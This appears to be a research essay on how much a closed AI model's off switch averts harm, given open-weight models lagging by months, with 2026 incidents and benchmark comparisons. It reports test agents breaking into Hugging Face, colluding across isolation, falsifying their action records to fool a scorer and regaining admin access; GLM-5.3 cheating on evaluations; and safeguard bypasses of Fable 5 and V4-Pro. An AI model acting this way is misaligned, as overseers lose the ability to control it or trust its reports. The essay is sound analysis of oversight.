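METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of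 tampering with the models the company hosts for the public.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but it acted too late. A monitoring tool gave a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised part of its research system. It took that part offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July and stopped the tests soon afterwards. By then Hugging Face had detected the agents and stopped them on its own systems.

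The power to stop these agents would have been just as useful with a comparable open model available. No customer had asked for the break-in, so nobody would have turned to another model to carry it out after OpenAI stopped the tests. GLM-5.2 had been available to download since the middle of June, but OpenAI would probably still have prevented this attack on Hugging Face if it had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped until it had secured its systems. Somebody else might lose control of agents that run on GLM-5.2, but that would be a separate accident.

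GLM-5.2 helped the victim after the attack. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. An open model can thus reduce the harm that remains when the developer of a closed model fails to shut it down in time.

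Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, The Next Web reports. Unlike Hugging Face, many victims have neither skilled security staff nor their own computers for running large models.

### Unreleased systems and models that do not stop

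According to OpenAI (2026), the research model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Outsiders had never been able to use it, so they could not switch to a substitute. Even after a closed developer releases its most capable system, users cannot fully replace it while open models lag behind. If such a system does harm on its own, *s* is close to zero, and the developer's ability to stop it is one of the main protections.

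This also means a company can publish an older model without giving up control of its newest one. Open models may reach the newer system's level some months later, and their users may lose control of them too. But by then the developer will probably have an even more capable system to keep under control.

A shutdown is also more likely to fail with a system of this kind. If *c* is the chance that it works in time, then the harm it averts on average is

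*c* × H × (1 − *s* × *q*).

In the example of the faulty model, setting *c* to 0.5, another invented figure, lowers the 91% averted to about 46%. A model that is not corrigible would lower *c*, for instance by hiding its actions so that the developer noticed too late. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsified parts were small, and the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer rather than avoid a shutdown, but a developer relying on such records could still miss a warning sign.

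OpenAI's clean-up also took longer than stopping the tests. Its staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents left behind. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but later found another version still in use, which it shut down on 29 July. All of this happened on computers that OpenAI controlled.

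If a model copies its own weights to computers elsewhere, the copy is a perfect substitute for the original, with *q* equal to 1 and *s* equal to the share of the harm that the copy can still do. The developer may not know that the copy exists. This failure could happen even if there were no open rivals.

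## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

The argument that one developer's off switch is worth little assumes that a comparable open model is freely available. Whether one exists depends mostly on the age of the closed model. In tests from 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly two to eight months behind the best closed ones, so an open equal almost certainly exists for a closed model from last year but not for one from last week. For models in between, the answer depends on the task and on how one measures the lag.

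### How to measure a lag

Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The simplest way to turn scores into months is to count back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day the public could use a closed model with an equal or higher score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method on 3 December. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score, so the lag at release was about two months.

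The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. None had by 3 December, when open models were 93 days behind, meaning they matched the level of ability that closed models had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag at release, by contrast, is how long Fable 5.1 had no open equal.

The measured lag also depends on which closed model is the reference point. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on a general index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are also uncertain, with a plausible range for K2.6 of 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one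 is clearly better. Under this rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would have been six if the open model had to have the higher score.

Converting a gap in score into time can suggest a different lag from the one researchers report. Over the same five months, open models trailed by 8 points on average. Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points equal nearly seven months of progress.

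How much difference in ability a lag represents depends on how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and puts the lag at about 4.4 months. The task length closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If it had been doubling every three months, the same difference in ability would have meant a lag of only 2.4 months. A shorter lag therefore doesn't always mean that open models have moved closer to closed models in ability.

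Easy tests can hide the gap between open and closed models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open model solved 98.6% of one set of advanced school mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 99.5%. Scores that high leave almost no room for a difference to appear. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

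### General ability

Epoch AI's four-month figure replaced its October 2025 estimate, which put the average lag since the start of 2023 at about three months. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek's V2 took 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The uncertainty range for the three-month average was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI changed its method slightly for the later estimate, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

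The US government's testers at CAISI have generally found longer lags. They put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. They judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. CAISI's use of private tests may explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on those.

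*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. It counts three eras, each starting when a closed developer introduced a new kind of ability. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which began the era of models that work as agents. But three eras allow only two halvings, and the latest one depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Open models needed six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests.

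Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed in June that such trends can be misleading. On one popular index, the lag had been falling since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust this result and repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

Raschka's measurement from that same day does show a lag. It used another index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, on which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't fall steadily either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December.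 That matters to companies that won't use Chinese models, but few criminals are likely to care where a model was made.

Closed models had also just improved. Fable 5.2 raised the best score on Epoch AI's index from 169 in October to 174 in November, a gain that would normally take about four months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle, which fits this pattern better than a steady decline does.

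### Hacking ability

UK AISI published the most detailed public comparison of open and closed models on a dangerous ability in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because they were the open-weight models most likely to be the best at hacking, and compared them with earlier closed models in two ways.

It began with 70 short tasks, each testing a particular security skill. A technically trained person with little security experience could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require about ten years in the field. Every model had five attempts at each task. Overall and at each of the four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. With so few tasks at the hardest level, the tie there is less certain than the overall result. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months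 before it.

UK AISI then gave the models simulated company networks to attack. The main one has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

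These results give the range of four to seven months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble keeping to a long plan. The simulated networks also have nobody defending them. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

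The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attack on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half the price with either Opus model. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Safeguards were a minor obstacle. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI repeated the request until it complied.

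Kimi K3 seemed at first to have closed the gap. Moonshot began offering it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, a joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), rated K3's hacking ability much less favorably.

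In one test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on about 20 of the flaws, and K3 achieved it on none. In the simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 took over the whole network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

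The evaluators called these results preliminary. To measure full ability, they had switched off the American models' outer layers of safeguards, which a criminal would have to get past. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. So the models probably differed less in what a criminal could do with them than in their scores.

K3's poor showing doesn't contradict the lag of four to seven months. In April, only three months before K3 appeared, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. When closed models improve that fast, a model that is a few months behind is much less capable. On another set of long hacking tests, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first few in early 2026, and K3 has now done the same. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive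 Security Benchmarks* takes this as a sign that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks.

The next strong open model came within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues judged it similar to Mythos Preview, but it scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's hacking index, with 160 to Mythos Preview's 165 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October, the best closed models had reached 171.

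This is the basis for the six-to-seven-month lag that Barry reported in mid-October. It looks longer than AISI's July figure, but about a month and a half of it built up after the weights were due. At release, GLM-5.3 was probably about five months behind, well within AISI's range. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

| When | Who measured it | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General, average since 2023 | 3 months |
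| April 2026 | CAISI, as reported by Digital Watch | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
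| December 2026 | Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It isn't clear which is right.

### What the figures miss

All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, but developers have their models before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. Some models are never released. The true lag between the best closed and open models is therefore longer than the published one, perhaps by several months.

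For misuse, the lag should still be measured from the closed model's release date, because before then criminals have no access that a shutdown could cut off. But the published lag is a very poor guide to how far open-weight models trail a developer's most capable internal system, which may be a generation ahead of anything the researchers tested.

Scores can also make open models look more capable than they are. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score without making it equally useful on other tasks. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might beat Fable 5 on their own combined score, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. A model can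 also cheat during a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this in some of Irregular's evaluations.

Distillation might explain why K3 did so well in general tests and so badly at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from. If this is right, a closed developer's filters can slow the spread of a dangerous ability to other models as well as stop individual users. But GLM-5.3's progress a few weeks later shows that an open developer can still build a model that is very good at hacking.

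Very few people own the hardware needed to run Kimi K3. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-centre chips CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 20 of them just to hold K3, or 10 if someone compressed the weights to half a byte each. People can rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model, and AISI's estimate of $46 for a long attack with GLM-5.2 suggests the price would not deter a serious criminal. But a hosting company can close an account, which restores some of the control the developer gave up.

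The lag is longer for someone running a model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year.

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for any dangerous ability other than hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, against 95.5% for GPT-5.5, but answering exam questions is very different from helping someone make a weapon. Other tests suggest that the lag varies by task. Open models were about seven months behind at working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks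 that the best closed models did well. So a critic who calls a shutdown pointless because an open model is "comparable" has reasonable evidence about hacking but almost none about biological weapons.

### What a lag of several months is worth

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, which gives defenders what UK AISI calls preparation time. A developer's off switch helps protect this time by denying criminals the closed model until an open one catches up.

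Some closed model is nearly always in such a period. Cloutier and colleagues counted a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average since late 2025. At any given time, the newest two or three of these would have no open equal if the lag were four months, and about four would have none if it were seven months.

Several months is enough to find a great many flaws, as defenders with early access to Mythos Preview did, but finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Publishing a fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Once an open model can do this, software makers have to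 deliver fixes within days of publishing them, and they need to use the months before then to prepare.

In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Hospitals and small firms with old equipment may need more than seven months for work that a browser maker can do in one. But an organisation that replaces its unsupported machines and learns to install updates quickly is also safer against the next model, so even a short delay can have lasting value.

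A shutdown during this period also takes the model away from defenders, unless the developer still lets vetted ones use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. For other dangers, the value of a few months' delay depends on whether people can use it to prepare. People can repair software in weeks, but developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes much longer than the lags in the table.

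## Do people cut off from a closed model turn to an open one?

Some do, but nearly all the evidence concerns lawful users. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two newest models within hours of a government order and kept the publicly available one offline for about two and a half weeks. Some software developers started using a new Chinese open-weight model during that time, though probably more because it was new and cheap than because of the shutdown. Nobody has published a measurement of what criminals did in those weeks. The evidence about criminals comes from other cases, in which attackers chose closed models or police took away a tool they used.

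### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted members of Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

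On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing, told government officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at Anthropic. An export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, which it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

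The directive barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced).

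A developer can cut off particular users only if it knows who they are. Anthropic knew who was using Mythos 5, and some of those users got it back early. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use it again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

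During the outage, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Government testers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, in return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security weaknesses itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models.

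### Was there anything to gain from switching it off?

White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's account on 13 June. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly". He also thought Anthropic was being inconsistent because it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon but was now dismissing a way to operate that weapon as minor.

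The news outlet Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of having already used the bypass. But it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. If a rival developer had been distilling the model, a shutdown would have stopped it from collecting more outputs. A shutdown would have this benefit even if comparable open models already existed, and it could delay the arrival of better ones.

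Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only routine abilities that other models already had. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It then tested whether eight models could demonstrate the exploit, and all of them could. Seven were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Only Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was open-weight.

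Kimi K2.7, the open model, matters most here because the government could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. If all eight models had been closed, the government could in principle have ordered their developers to withdraw them too, which would have made the ability much harder to obtain. On Anthropic's evidence, switching off Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this particular ability from attackers, and a wider order would not have done much more.

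A government official, however, told Axios that other models posed no similar threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. If the bypass had unlocked all of the model's hacking abilities, no open-weight model could have replaced it in June. Anthropic's test covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But the government published no evidence that anyone had obtained more.

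Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, supported Anthropic's reading. She had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and concluded that restricting the models would harm defence without impeding attackers, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. She also thought nobody could remove the ability without making the models worse at repairing software. Anthropic's later fix partly supports this, since it blocks more legitimate work, but it also shows that the repair Sacks had asked for was possible.

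Anthropic has since included this argument about other models in a proposed system for scoring jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models, and the score is low if those tools can already do the same. Every capable open-weight release would then lower the score of some jailbreaks of closed models and make an urgent response to them less likely.

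### The security leaders' letter

On Sunday 14 June a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and 126 when SC Media counted them the following week. The signatories included senior staff at Adobe, Zoom and the security company Sophos.

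The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Like Anthropic, they said people could get the results that had alarmed the government from GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and from the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7. They also stressed that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, who were hurrying to fix flaws before attackers found them. Some disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all, but they agreed that any controls should rest on scientific evidence and a transparent process.

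Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could show how a flaw might be exploited, but that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help. This supports the claim that criminals lost little when Fable 5 went offline. It also implies that Mythos had no open substitute.

Zack Korman, co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, objected that the letter's statements "contradict each other". They are in tension, because if Kimi 2.7 can do the same work as Fable 5, defenders can use Kimi too and lose as little from the shutdown as attackers do. The statements could be reconciled if the bypass gave attackers only a small part of Fable 5's ability, which Kimi could match, while the shutdown took the whole model from defenders. But Fable 5's safeguards also stopped defenders from using much of what the model could do. According to the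 letter, security specialists had joked about its strict guardrails on launch day.

The defenders who lost most were therefore the few with Mythos 5, and Korman pointed out that most defenders never had access to Mythos. Those with Mythos 5 had been using it for three days. The approved American organisations got permission to use it again two weeks later, while foreign organisations waited longer. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had received access to Mythos through Glasswing before the order. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, which would replace one closed American model with another.

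In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, also wrote that the shutdown hurt defenders. He described how Mozilla's Firefox team had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had repaired 97 of them. The backlog of about 1,500 known flaws weakens the complaint somewhat, because a pause of two or three weeks in finding new ones need not have made anyone less secure. The loss would be greater if the projects had been counting on the same models to help with the repairs.

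Krikorian objected mainly to how the government had used the switch. It published no technical finding and no threshold that the model had crossed, and it offered no independent review or way to contest the decision. Sacks and Anthropic gave incompatible accounts, and outsiders could not use the public record to choose between them. Krikorian accepted that Mythos was a real security concern, but argued that an export control works only on something kept in one place, and that similar abilities were spreading. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the ban, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed within days, though Krikorian did not claim that either equalled Mythos. A shutdown in such conditions could bring "friction and time", which Krikorian considered worth something but not the same as safety.

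Most security measures work by slowing attackers down, so friction and safety are less distinct than Krikorian suggests. A lock that takes a burglar ten minutes to pick is still useful if the police arrive in five. Whether the friction from this shutdown was useful depends on how long it delayed attackers and what defenders did with that time. The record on defenders' use of the time is poor, because the shutdown also took a tool away from them.

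### Where the lawful users went

People who lost Fable 5 could use an older Claude model, another company's closed model or an open-weight one. The best public record of their choices comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each developer's weekly share of the text that customers sent through OpenRouter in June. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 late in the second week.

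| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after the shutdown, and the blog post attributes most of the loss to customers moving to GLM. The timing doesn't fit this well. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic cut off Fable 5, but the model first appears in OpenRouter's figures on 16 June. Until then, customers who wanted a GLM model could use its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). If people had rushed from Fable 5 to GLM, GLM-5.1's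 traffic should have risen at once. Instead, it fell to 42 billion on the Saturday after the shutdown and 36 billion on the Sunday, then recovered only to 50 billion on the Monday. It jumped to 231 billion on the Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 arrived, so interest in GLM seems to have followed the new release.

The traffic volumes also suggest that most of GLM's growth came from somewhere other than Anthropic. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth. GLM gained roughly 1.8 trillion over the same period, allowing for the older model's traffic, which the weekly table wrongly shows as zero. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, gained about 0.6 trillion, which would be enough to account for Anthropic's whole loss.

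Most of Anthropic's customers appear to have stayed. Its traffic in the last week of June, when Fable 5 was off, was about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. The simplest explanation is that people kept using Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models, which required no new account and hardly any new code.

All these figures are net changes, so they could hide customers who left while others arrived. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they can change models very easily. Gordon reported that the four models they used most in the week of the shutdown all came from Chinese companies. If even these customers didn't leave Anthropic in large numbers, ordinary businesses were probably even slower to leave.

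Spending records suggest that American businesses were already turning to open models before the shutdown in June. Ramp, a company that helps American businesses manage their spending, tracks how many of them pay for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models. Of the businesses that bought AI, 4.5% were paying for such a platform in January and 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). The July figure was 6.1%. The share grew by about a quarter of a percentage point a month before the shutdown and at about the same rate afterward. These platforms also offer closed models, so the figures are only a rough guide to the use of open ones.

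Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July, with Fable 5 back, Anthropic was selling to 43.5% of American businesses, 1.1 points more than in June. Companies buying AI for the first time still chose the American developers. The growth in open models came from businesses that already spent heavily on AI.

The response may have been small partly because few businesses needed Fable 5. A month after its return, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent with the company. Ramp's sample leans towards technology firms, so the true share is probably lower. Customers had also had less than four days to build on the model before the shutdown. If Anthropic had switched off all its models, or one that companies had used for a year, many more people would have needed a replacement.

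Businesses have other reasons to adopt open models. Fortune (2026) lists lower prices, more freedom to adapt the model and more confidence that a supplier won't train competing products on their data. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in June, while Fable 5 cost $50. A customer who had already moved most work to DeepSeek to save money would barely notice the loss of Fable 5, and would not appear in any count of people who switched because of the shutdown.

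Lawful customers also face obstacles that criminals don't. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might use the suspended models, directly or indirectly, and to check their customer commitments, data-handling rules and industry regulations before sending the work to another model. The technical step can be quick, since two popular coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, offered GLM-5.2 on the day of its release. The slow pace at which businesses switched in June is therefore a poor guide to how quickly attackers would switch.

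### What the shutdown taught customers to expect

A shutdown may also change which models people choose before the next one. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 by contrasting it with models that could suddenly become unavailable, and its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected companies and governments to look at non-US models, including Chinese open-weight ones, until Washington clarified its criteria.

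If customers act on this, each shutdown reduces the number of people the next one can affect. The effect would be strongest for shutdowns that customers consider arbitrary. Few people would abandon a supplier for withdrawing a model that was giving dangerous medical advice, but a foreign hospital that lost Fable 5 because of its staff's nationality has good reason to want a model nobody can take away. The published rules Krikorian demands would therefore have a practical benefit, because customers are more likely to keep using a model with an off switch if they trust the switch.

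So far the evidence for such a change is mainly statements and share prices. Ramp's figures show no acceleration in July, though a government or large company may take more than a month to change suppliers.

### What attackers did

Nobody has published a measurement of misuse before, during and after the shutdown, so we don't know how much harm Anthropic prevented. To measure this, investigators would need to know what attackers were doing with Fable 5 before 12 June and what the same people did afterwards with other tools. There may have been very little misuse to measure. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it said that nobody had shown it a bypass that had led to a harmful result. If hardly anyone was misusing the model, the shutdown prevented almost no harm, whether or not attackers had a substitute, and we can't learn from it whether criminals switch to open models.

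A developer would struggle to measure this alone. When it closes a hacker's account, it sees the requests stop, but if the hacker then downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't see what happens next. Records from the attacker's own computer are more informative because they show every tool the attacker used, whoever made it.

OALABS Research, a malware analysis group, obtained records of this kind in 2026, when it received a copy of a lone hacker's working files. The hacker had been launching attacks from someone else's computer and, according to Uren, had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled, and had edited a CV on the same machine, revealing their full name and home city, Addis Ababa. OALABS was struck by how much of the expertise the models had supplied.

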